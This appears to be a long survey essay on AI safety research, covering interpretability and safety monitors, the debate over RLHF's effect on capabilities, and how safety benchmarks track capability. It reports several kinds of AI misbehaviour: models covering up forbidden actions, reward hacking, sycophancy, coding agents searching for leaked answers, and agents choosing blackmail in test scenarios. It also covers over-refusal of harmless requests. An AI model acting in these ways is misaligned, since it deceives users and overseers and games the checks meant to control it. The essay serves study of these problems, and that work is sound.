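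Natural language autoencoders also produce false claims. Given a passage about a royal dynasty, one might name a king who doesn't appear in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions of several neighboring words. Claims about the passage's contents are easy to check, but the researchers could only indirectly test claims about the model's unstated suspicions. They found that the descriptions mentioned being tested more often during tests than during real use, and less often after the tests were made more realistic.

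In another experiment, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. The agents found the cause more often when they had a natural language autoencoder, and could find it without seeing the training data that had misaligned the model.

### What Anthropic trusts these tools to do

Anthropic had long aimed to understand its models' mechanisms completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team now favors work likely to help within about 18 months, because a complete account has proved difficult and Anthropic needs interpretability for problems it already has. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was representing when it acted.

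The other reason is that the main alternative to interpretability, reading the reasoning that models write out, is getting weaker. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The Gemini shutdown case was easy to investigate because the model had written out its confusion. If a future model doesn't write such thoughts down, investigators will need some way to look at its internal activity.

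Anthropic now runs safety monitors in production that are based on tools for translating a network's activity into text. But Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. An investigator can check the details of a conversation that a monitor flags, but the absence of a flag is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. The original research program was supposed to make that evidence strong, and no current tool does so.

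### Did researchers misread the evidence?

Cammarata's essay, published in October 2026, is about whether that promise deserves another try. He went back to InceptionV1 and concluded that the supposed examples of superposition were mistakes. The neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape that appears in both, according to Newsroom America's report on the essay (2026). For the car hidden among the dogs, he found that no later neuron reads the combination back out. This was the only such circuit he and Olah ever showed, and Cammarata knows of no other published example.

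He also retrained the classifier with newer design features meant to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same, and 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons causes superposition, neurons in the small versions should have mixed unrelated concepts. Instead, they represented broader concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car. This is his strongest evidence about image classifiers because it tested a prediction that could fail. But a language model has to store far more facts and may need to compress them more.

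For language models, Cammarata offers a rough estimate from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. He treats a neuron's positive and negative values separately, calling each sign a pole. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. The 2023 figures look much lower, with a median score of 0 out of 14 and 1.7% of neurons interpretable. But the models, tools and scoring have all changed since then, so the gap doesn't measure how wrong the earlier researchers were.

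Cammarata calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis. He warns that the 90% figure depends on how much weight one gives to weak activity and on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He counts this as one job that branched out, a process he calls recursive generalization. A skeptic could object that a clever person can connect almost any two things after the fact. Watching neurons develop during training, as Cammarata does, partly answers this objection, because it shows whether the connecting steps occurred.

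His colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability startup, then made measurements that depend less on such judgments. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each word through a few of its many groups of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron values in those groups to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron they tested. Given only the description, a judge could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text seldom includes closely related topics, such as a passage about Utah when the neuron responds to Colorado. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's values with ones predicted from its description, which undid 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching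 the neuron off.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, suggest why earlier researchers found neurons confusing. They looked at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model is active for both a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and a question about the Gospels. The inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model toward the word "John". In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. Individual facts depended on many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

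### Are neurons useful for safety?

A neuron can have a clear meaning and still not be useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap also tested whether neurons are useful. They chose neurons using descriptions and example texts, without further training, and compared them with tools built for each task.

| Task | Result with neurons |
|---|---|
| Detecting harmful text | Generally better than keyword or similarity search, usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples |
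| Steering a model's behavior | About as good as trained methods |
| Auditing a model with a hidden behavior | Helped the auditor find it |
| Checking "unlearned" models | Helped to show that most methods tested seem to hide dangerous knowledge, not remove it |

The detection result resembles what DeepMind found with SAEs. If a company knows what it wants to catch and can collect examples, training a classifier on those examples still works best. Neurons look more promising for investigations, where labels don't exist. The unlearning result matters in practice because a company might release a model believing it has removed the knowledge that would help hackers, when someone could restore it.

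### The replies

Newsroom America reported two skeptical replies. Chris Potts, who has defended interpretability research against its critics, considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton, from the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Hilton's figure is compatible with the 90%. A mechanic could name 90% of an engine's parts without knowing how it runs, and a language model has far more parts, which combine differently for every sentence.

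inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous reply, tested how far the Goodfire team's result extends. That team had measured sparsity in only one model, keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the groups chosen for each word. inneratom-ai allowed the same 2.9% rise in error and measured 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, which doesn't divide its neurons into groups, the share a model has to keep falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models get larger. That is still well above the 7.8% in the Goodfire study. The number of neurons needed for each word also rises, and the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. For anyone tracing a computation by hand, the number matters more than the share.

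Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The residual stream is a running list of numbers that carries information from layer to layer, and the neurons sit in blocks that read from and write to it. Linsefors argues that the stream has much more need for compression, and that interference in the neurons would cause too much noise. If this is right, Cammarata could be correct about neurons while SAEs still have superposition to untangle in the residual stream.

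### What would settle it

The dispute about superposition in neurons is over whether circuits like the supposed one in InceptionV1 are common. Researchers could search several language models for a concept spread over neurons that mostly do unrelated things, then remove just that combination and check whether later neurons stop responding to the concept. They should first run the same search on small networks built to use superposition, to confirm that it can find such circuits. Cammarata would be wrong if the search then found many of them in language models, while the case for abandoning neurons would fail if it found almost none.

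His positive claim needs a separate test that uses randomly chosen neurons and includes their weak activity. Tigges and colleagues list results that would have counted against them, such as neurons whose strongest responses don't fit any short description. Outside researchers could look for such results in many models, and replace the random text with text that almost fits a neuron's description, such as passages about Utah for the Colorado neuron.

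Neither result would show that safety depends on reverse engineering. To test that, researchers could plant hidden flaws in some models, leave others clean, and give them all to separate teams with equal time. One team would study neurons and circuits, another would use natural language autoencoders, and a third would only question the models. If the circuits team found flaws that the others missed, without raising more false alarms on the clean models, its work would be worth the extra effort. The original promise was to rule flaws out, which is a higher standard. The team would have to declare some models free of a given kind of flaw and be right even about flaws that appear only in situations nobody had tested.

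## Was learning from human feedback a safety success or a capability gain?

Learning from human feedback went from simulated robots to a commercial language model in five years, while reverse engineering is still mostly a research project. The method succeeded both as safety research and as product development. It made language models follow instructions more reliably and invent fewer facts, which also made them much easier to sell. Critics argue that this sped up the development of the systems the method's inventors were worried about.

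### From comparisons to a trained model

Few people could write a formula for a good answer, but most can say which of two answers is better. RLHF turns those comparisons into a score that a computer can maximize.

People first compare outputs from the model, such as two answers to the same question. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. It reads a question and an answer and gives the answer a score r. If answers A and B score r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

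P = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when they differ by 1, and 88% when they differ by 2. Chess ratings predict who will win a game in the same way.

Training the reward model minimizes a loss, −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the model scored A one point above B, the loss is 0.31 when the person chose A and 1.31 when the person chose B, and training changes the weights more in the second case.

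In the last step, the language model writes answers, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from its starting point. For a question x and an answer y, training maximizes the average of

r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where π is the probability that the model now gives to the answer, π₀ is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.1 and an answer scores 3. If training has made that answer 100 times as likely as before, the penalty is 0.1 × 4.6 = 0.46, and the total falls to 2.54.

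The penalty matters because the reward model was trained only on answers much like the starting model's. Its scores for very different answers are unreliable, and training will push the model toward answers that are wrongly scored highly. Hendrycks and colleagues later used this danger to justify robustness research.

### Backflips from an hour of judgments

In their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues hid the true score from the learning system and let it learn only from comparisons. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then watched pairs of clips lasting a second or two. They needed about three to five seconds for each choice. (The researchers assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% in the example above to about 71%.)

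On eight simulated robot tasks, the system trained on human judgments nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true score after 700 comparisons. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. In a racing game, it beat the system trained on the true score, because people gave credit for getting closer to other cars before passing any. In Q*bert, the system trained on human judgments never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge.

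The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no obvious formula for the reward. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their time.

The low cost was probably the most important result. For an Atari game, 5,000 human comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing cost about $25. Researchers had been training systems on human feedback since at least 2009, but on much simpler tasks. Christiano later recalled that most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought it was impractical to rely on expensive human judgments.

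### InstructGPT

OpenAI then applied the method to GPT-3, which could continue a text fluently but often did not do what the user wanted. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. They wrote good answers to roughly 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers. This was an efficient way to train the reward model, because one ranking of nine answers gives 36 comparisons. The final stage used 31,000 prompts from OpenAI's customers.

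Contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when the researchers first showed GPT-3 examples of good answers. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should contain only what is in the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

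Training the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. It also lowered scores on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an "alignment tax" and worried that companies would not adopt a method with a high one. They removed most of it by mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training. Adversarial training of image classifiers never had such small drawbacks, which is a large part of why the two research programs fared so differently.

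The safety results were less consistent. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but without that instruction the two were about equally toxic. When told to be toxic, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3, so its safety depended partly on what the user asked for. It was also no less biased than GPT-3. During training, the contractors prioritized helping the user over avoiding harm, and Ouyang and colleagues described the model's willingness to follow harmful instructions as perhaps its greatest limitation.

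### What the raters reward

InstructGPT's reward model correctly predicted the choices of the contractors it was trained on about 72% of the time, and those of other contractors about 70% of the time. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the model was nearly as good at predicting a contractor's choice as another contractor would have been. But a model that predicted the contractors perfectly would still reproduce their mistakes.

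InstructGPT hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the result. The researchers suspected this was partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain facts. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT accepted the premise and offered several theories. The researchers attributed this to a shortage of training questions with false premises.

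A system can also learn to exploit errors in the reward model that no person would make. This is a form of reward hacking, which safety researchers had described in 2016. In one of the 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start and never updated the reward model. In Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, and the same volley went on forever. A program that knew the true score had made the comparisons, so human error did not cause the failure. The reward model had learned only from early play, and its predictions were unreliable for what the system did later. Collecting new comparisons during training helps to prevent this.

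New comparisons don't help when the people making them are themselves fooled. OpenAI's 2017 announcement described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. It instead learned to get the evaluator's approval by putting its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be holding the object.

Sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, is the best-known version of this problem in chatbots. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model will learn to score agreement highly. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened another reward that had been limiting sycophancy.

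Human feedback may not be the main cause of sycophancy. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models were more sycophantic, both among chat models and among base models, which have learned to predict text but have not had chat training. The correlation between capability and resistance to sycophancy was −0.67 for chat models and −0.66 for base models. A better text predictor is probably better at working out what the user believes and writing text that agrees. Training on human feedback could worsen this habit or remove it, depending on what raters reward.

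### Its place in training by 2026

Human comparisons are now a smaller part of a larger training process. Developers often have another language model make the comparisons, which is cheaper. They also use a lot of reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as math problems with known answers or code that has to pass tests. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, got most of its reasoning ability from such rewards, and used learned preferences later in training to make the model helpful and harmless.

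A checkable reward removes the need for a human rater, but a model can still cheat, for instance by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. The leading companies publish too little about their training for outsiders to know how much of it still depended on human comparisons of outputs in 2026.

### Christiano's case for the work

In early 2023, Paul Christiano defended his reasons for working on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. He thought the simplest plausible way to align a powerful AI system was to have people evaluate its actions, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and train it to take actions they rated highly. He expected the simple version to have problems because people can't always judge the consequences of an action, and because a system might behave well until it was too powerful for anyone to correct.

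RLHF was supposed to be the first step toward fixing those problems. One proposed fix, debate, has two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Another, amplification, gives human evaluators AI assistants that help them with parts of a hard question. Both require a system to learn from expensive human judgments, so neither could work unless RLHF did. Christiano also thought researchers would learn more from building the basic version and watching it fail than from arguing about how it might fail. He said it was hard to interest people in a method for fixing RLHF's flaws before anyone had built RLHF or seen those flaws.

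He thought the work had done little to speed up AI. Training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, he said, and companies could fix many obvious faults in cruder ways. Safety researchers were a small share of the people improving language models, and if RLHF became important to profits, he argued, somebody would certainly have developed it. He guessed that his own work at OpenAI had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years, bringing powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

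Christiano also argued that holding back useful methods could backfire, because people would underestimate what AI systems could do and then rush to catch up once they found out. He thought this would cancel most of the benefit of going slower. One reader replied that it would be even better if everyone found out and then decided not to rush. That is true, but it depends on restraint that Christiano wasn't counting on.

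He did not think improving RLHF was automatically good for alignment, and he thought researchers should have to explain which important failure their work addresses. He favored work on questions whose answers people can't easily judge, on failures too rare or too damaging to learn from after they happen, and on cases where a model seems to have information that it leaves out of its answers to the user.

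### Did RLHF make ChatGPT possible?

OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied to Christiano that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and Habryka estimated that it had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI.

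Christiano answered that ChatGPT also had a much better underlying model than the original GPT-3. He thought it succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could use, released when the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He also thought that training on good sample conversations would have had a very similar effect. As evidence, he said he had seen only modest differences between two earlier OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, although only the latter used full RLHF.

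That comparison doesn't show how much human ratings contributed, because both models had learned from them. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate model outputs that human reviewers rated highly. The modest difference shows that the reinforcement learning step added little there. The two models may also have differed in other ways.

In a cleaner test, Ouyang and colleagues compared the finished InstructGPT model with a version trained only to imitate contractors' answers, and contractors preferred the finished model 73% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with "nearly as well", though a preference rate measures how often an answer is preferred, not by how much. A larger or more carefully chosen set of sample answers might also have narrowed the gap.

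Habryka also cited Microsoft's Bing Chat, which became notorious in early 2023 for threatening and insulting users. Some people guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka argued that the result was too erratic to sell. Others pointed out that earlier models trained without RLHF had behaved better, so the problem may have been bad training data. Habryka's argument is weak evidence because it depends on a guess about how Microsoft trained the model.

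The two also tried to estimate the size of the effect. Habryka guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, and that it could easily have been 50% higher or lower depending on conditions. He attributed about half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, to how well AI products did. His $10 billion would then be 8% to 20% of that amount, which he considered reasonable for the most successful AI product to date.

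Christiano had thought the figure absurdly high, but accepted it once he saw how broadly Habryka was defining AI investment. He estimated that an extra 2 to 5% of investment might bring powerful AI closer by a week or two, and guessed that overall, not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated a delay of 8 to 16 weeks because he expected more of the new money to go directly into building the most advanced systems and worried about drawing more companies into the race.

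These estimates are closer than the tone of the argument suggests. They measure the effect of ChatGPT as a whole, and Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of it, or a minimum of about 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano would have credited RLHF with much less. Nobody has good data on any of this, and a small change in an assumption shifts the answer by weeks.

### Without the safety researchers

Safety researchers did not invent learning from human judgments, and others were already teaching language models to follow instructions. In 2021, Google released FLAN, a collection of standard language tasks rewritten as instructions. Ouyang and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-3 on FLAN, and contractors preferred InstructGPT to that copy 78% of the time. The researchers thought this was mostly because standard collections consist of tasks that a computer can grade, such as classification and question answering.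 Those tasks made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while about 57% were for open-ended writing and brainstorming.

A company with paying customers would have noticed that mismatch. The obvious remedy is to pay people to write good answers to real requests, and then to ask them which of the model's answers they like. Finding it would probably not have taken many years. Christiano pointed out that John Schulman's team built ChatGPT, and argued that Schulman, a specialist in reinforcement learning, would have turned to language models anyway and done this or something equally good.

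Habryka objected that Schulman also cared about safety and might have dropped the idea if colleagues had warned him that it would speed up commercialization. Better evidence would be an RLHF team at a company with no ties to Christiano's group, but Habryka knew of none when ChatGPT came out. Anthropic had an RLHF team, but many of its people had come from OpenAI. He also complained that some defenders had told him both that their work on RLHF mattered because nobody else would do it and that it did no harm through commercialization because somebody else would have done it.

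Another reader pointed out that if RLHF would have arrived anyway, the early work did little harm but also little good. Christiano replied that most research matters by making things happen sooner or in a better way. This is fair, but it applies equally to the harm. If safety researchers brought RLHF forward by a year, companies had an extra year to profit from it and alignment researchers had an extra year to build on it, so the dispute is about which group made better use of that year.

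Christiano said he had planned to move quickly from RLHF to debate and amplification, but that most of the follow-up methods did not work well on GPT-3. They needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. Researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime, which he called the most compelling argument against his work having had much impact. He still thought the work was worthwhile, partly because it taught safety researchers how to turn an idea into a working system.

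### How Ren and colleagues separated safety from capability

InstructGPT was more truthful and more useful than GPT-3, so a company could describe the same result as progress on safety or on capability. Ren and colleagues wanted to distinguish the two by measurement, because they found plausible arguments on both sides of almost every case.

Each model's capability score is a weighted total of its results on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The scores on each test were first rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the weights were then chosen to spread the models' totals out as much as possible. For 26 chat models, the capability score captured about 71% of the variation across all 12 tests.

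They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 1, 3, 2, 4 on safety. Two of them differ by one place, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, and opposite rankings give −1.

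The capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other, so a safety benchmark that correlates with them about as strongly is hard to distinguish from another capability test. Ren and colleagues called correlations below 0.4 low.

| What the benchmark is meant to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
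| | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Knowledge of ethical norms | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Supervising systems that know more than people | GPQA | 0.78 |
| | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Robustness to a fixed set of hard inputs | ANLI (text) | 0.82 |
| | ImageNet-A (photographs) | 0.98 |
| Robustness to deliberate attacks | Three kinds of jailbreak | −0.28 to −0.43 |
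| | Projected gradient descent (images) | −0.42 |
| Avoiding social bias | Three benchmarks | −0.37 to 0.33 |
| Ethical behavior in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Resisting sycophancy | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

The benchmarks at the top of the table are the most relevant to RLHF. Chatbot Arena asks members of the public to choose between two anonymous chatbots' answers, and RLHF trains a model to win almost exactly this kind of comparison. Some base models with no chat training beat many chat models on MT-Bench. If "alignment" means that people like the answers, a developer can improve it just by building a more capable model.

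Small differences in how researchers calculate a score can decide which group a benchmark falls into. Calibration, for example, means that a model is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. One common measure, the Brier score, is a squared error in which lower is better. In its simplest form, it equals

(accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

for answers given with the same confidence. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and it scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is right 95% of the time but reports 85% confidence scores 0.01 + 0.0475, or about 0.06. The badly calibrated model gets the better score because it is more accurate. In the language-model tests, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure based only on the first term had a correlation of 0.20.

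Robustness results also depend on the kind of test. ImageNet-A is a fixed set of photographs that fooled earlier classifiers, and better classifiers get them right. The gradient attack is computed separately for each network, and the more accurate networks did slightly worse against it, which is consistent with robust classifiers being less accurate on ordinary images. The jailbreaks test adaptive attack less than they seem to, because Ren and colleagues took them from an existing set developed against other models.

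### Problems with the method

With 26 models, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation of at least 0.39, positive or negative, about one time in 20. The cutoff of 0.4 for a "low" correlation is therefore close to what chance could produce. The models also come in families with similar training, so they provide less independent evidence than 26 unrelated models would. These problems don't undermine the correlations of 0.8 and above, but they make the exact figures for bias and jailbreaks uncertain.

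In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) showed how badly a small sample can mislead. They studied language-model agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Among seven models, those better at recognizing harmless behavior seemed more willing to carry out harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64 between the two safety scores. Among 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

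Correlation also doesn't measure the size of the effect. If the weakest model scores 50 on a safety benchmark and the strongest scores 52, the capability and safety rankings may agree perfectly even though extra capability barely helps. To account for this, a diagram in the paper sorts benchmarks by "slope" as well as correlation. In the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, nostalgebraist pointed out that the paper never defines slope, and that slope and correlation are mathematically related. One of the authors agreed that looking at how widely scores vary among models would be more natural.

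Even a large, reliable correlation doesn't show what causes it. The benchmark might be a capability test with a misleading name, or it might measure a real safety property that improves as models become more capable, perhaps with the help of methods such as RLHF.

### Later repetitions

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of which were meant to measure safety. They dropped eight for technical reasons. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior were more strongly related to capability than to other benchmarks of the same kind. More capable models tended to do worse on privacy and unsafe behavior. The main results held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

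BBQ is a benchmark of social bias, but its scores may partly reflect general capability. A typical question describes Maria and John going to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A sexist model might answer "John", but so might a model with poor reading comprehension. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with their scores on reasoning tests than with their scores on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues report that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases.

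They also found that a benchmark's format can matter more than its subject. Benchmarks graded by another language model tended to agree with each other whatever they were supposed to measure. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement between safety benchmarks doesn't prove the benchmarks are badly made, because safety may consist of several unrelated things.

Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so a developer who raises one safety score may lower another. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyzed the results of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single "safety" ability explained only 47% of the variation, while three separate abilities explained 77%.

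Safety on agent benchmarks is less tied to capability. Wang and colleagues found that scores on knowledge tests correlated with success at customer-service tasks (+0.60) but had no consistent relationship with safety. In fictional scenarios that tempted models to blackmail someone or leak secrets, more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse in an initial set of 21 (−0.44), but the relationship was much weaker in a larger set of 40 (−0.16). Some models didn't fit the pattern, however. Mistral-Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85% of its decisions, while o3-mini, which scored much higher on a test of graduate-level science, did so in 1%. Models with similar knowledge scores also differed in safety.

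These benchmarks also have flaws. AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks, counts a failed attempt as safe, so an incompetent model can look well behaved. On R-Judge, which tests how well models spot unsafe behavior in records of past actions, a program that always answers "unsafe" beats five of the 21 models on the official score. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a 2026 review, adds that current benchmarks don't estimate how likely real harm is.

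*PropensityBench* (2025) bears most directly on RLHF. It measures how readily models choose dangerous actions, and it found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, which is based on people's votes. The paper uses that rating as a measure of capability, while Ren and colleagues had listed the same leaderboard as a measure of alignment. Under either label, the rating is a poor guide to whether a model will do something dangerous when it has the chance.

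### Comparing versions of the same model

Correlations across different companies' models can't isolate the effect of RLHF, because the models also differ in size, data and much else. A better test is to train copies of one model in different ways and compare them. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will stick to such comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular, since building a better model raises the score more easily. But this kind of comparison works well for studying one training method, and the InstructGPT experiments come close to it.

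In those experiments, RLHF made the model invent fewer facts and follow instructions better. But the least toxic version was the one trained only to imitate contractors' answers. People also liked that version's text least, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that its replies were very short or broken. Training on human preferences moved the model toward text people liked, which in this case was not the least toxic text.

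## Were some programs too early rather than wrong?

The follow-up ideas to RLHF stalled partly because the language models of the time were too weak for them to work. Other safety research may have stalled for the same reason. If a method was only too early, people will probably adopt it once the systems it was meant for exist. If they deal with the problem in some other way, the early researchers were right about the danger but not about the remedy.

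"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) is a good case for this test. It lists five problems and illustrates each with an imaginary robot that cleans an office. Amodei and colleagues expected the problems to grow as AI systems became more autonomous and worked in more complicated surroundings, and thought this might explain why some had attracted so little study.

| Problem | What the cleaning robot might do | Main research up to about 2020 |
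|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because the direct route is faster | Penalties for disrupting the surroundings, tested in tiny simulated worlds |
| Reward hacking | Shut its eyes so that it sees no mess | Examples from games and simulations; rewards learned from people |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone, because nobody has time to check every decision | RLHF, debate and amplification |
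| Safe exploration | Try a wet mop in an electrical outlet | Learning methods that limit damage during training, tested in simulators |
| Distribution shift | Use factory-floor chemicals in an office | Detectors for unfamiliar inputs |

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking was already happening in 2016, but mostly where it could do no harm. Amodei and colleagues mention an evolved circuit that was supposed to keep time but instead acted as a radio, picking up the regular signals of a nearby computer. That December, OpenAI described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, so the program kept circling through the same three targets, crashing and catching fire. It scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

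"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) argued that such failures had general causes and weren't just careless mistakes by individual designers. For instance, a robot can judge an office only through its camera, so rewarding it for seeing no mess also rewards it for not looking. A measure can also stop working once a system tries to maximize it. Cleaning an office well may take a lot of bleach, but a robot rewarded for using bleach could pour it down the drain.

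Coding agents now have the same problem. To train one, developers often take an old bug from a public software project, reset the code to just before the fix, and reward the agent if its version passes hidden tests. If they forget to delete the project's later history, the agent can find the real fix and copy it.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) removed that history, cut off the network and gave agents 20 hard tasks from three large projects, with three runs per task. Nearly every model still tried to look up the answer. The models usually tried to solve the task first and started searching when they got stuck. They looked for later versions of the code, then for deleted records in the version-control system, and finally through the rest of the disk. They rarely did this on easy problems.

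Gui chose the tasks to provoke this behavior, so the result doesn't show how often it happens in ordinary use. The definition of cheating is also broad. It puts looking through installed packages in the most serious category, but an honest engineer might do that too in one of the tasks, which was to fix a package's dependencies. Gui thinks the models learned the habit in training environments that leaked answers. That is plausible, but the study doesn't compare models trained with and without leaks.

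*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports exploit rates of 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, 0.9% for GPT-4o, and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the highest in the study. These low rates don't contradict Gui's results, because Gui counted unsuccessful searches on problems selected for difficulty.

One prediction from 2016 has held up well. Amodei and colleagues expected that an agent which found an easy way to get a high reward would not be inclined to stop. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) let agents play a series of games that offered a way to cheat. Three of the five models tested cheated in this setup, often after several honest games, and they were much more likely to cheat once they had done it before. (Part of the increase may simply be that a model has to discover a trick before it can repeat it.)

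The early work named reward hacking and explained its causes well, but is harder to credit with a remedy. The 2016 paper suggested ten remedies, including limits on the maximum reward and deliberate loopholes that would raise an alarm if an agent used them. Gui's main protection was to isolate the agent. This was also on the list, but the idea came from computer security, and someone who had never heard of reward hacking would probably have hidden the answers too.

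### A penalty for breaking vases

A programmer can discourage a robot from breaking a vase by subtracting points when it does. But an office contains too many fragile things to list, so Amodei and colleagues suggested a general penalty for changing the environment. The simplest version measures how much the environment differs from its starting state. A robot with that penalty would also try to stop everyone else from changing anything.

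Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, worked out a better version. At each step the agent receives

r − βd,

where r is the reward for the task, d measures side effects, and β sets how much they count. To find d, the method compares the situation s after the agent's action with the situation s′ that would have followed if the agent had done nothing at that step:

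d = (1/N) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

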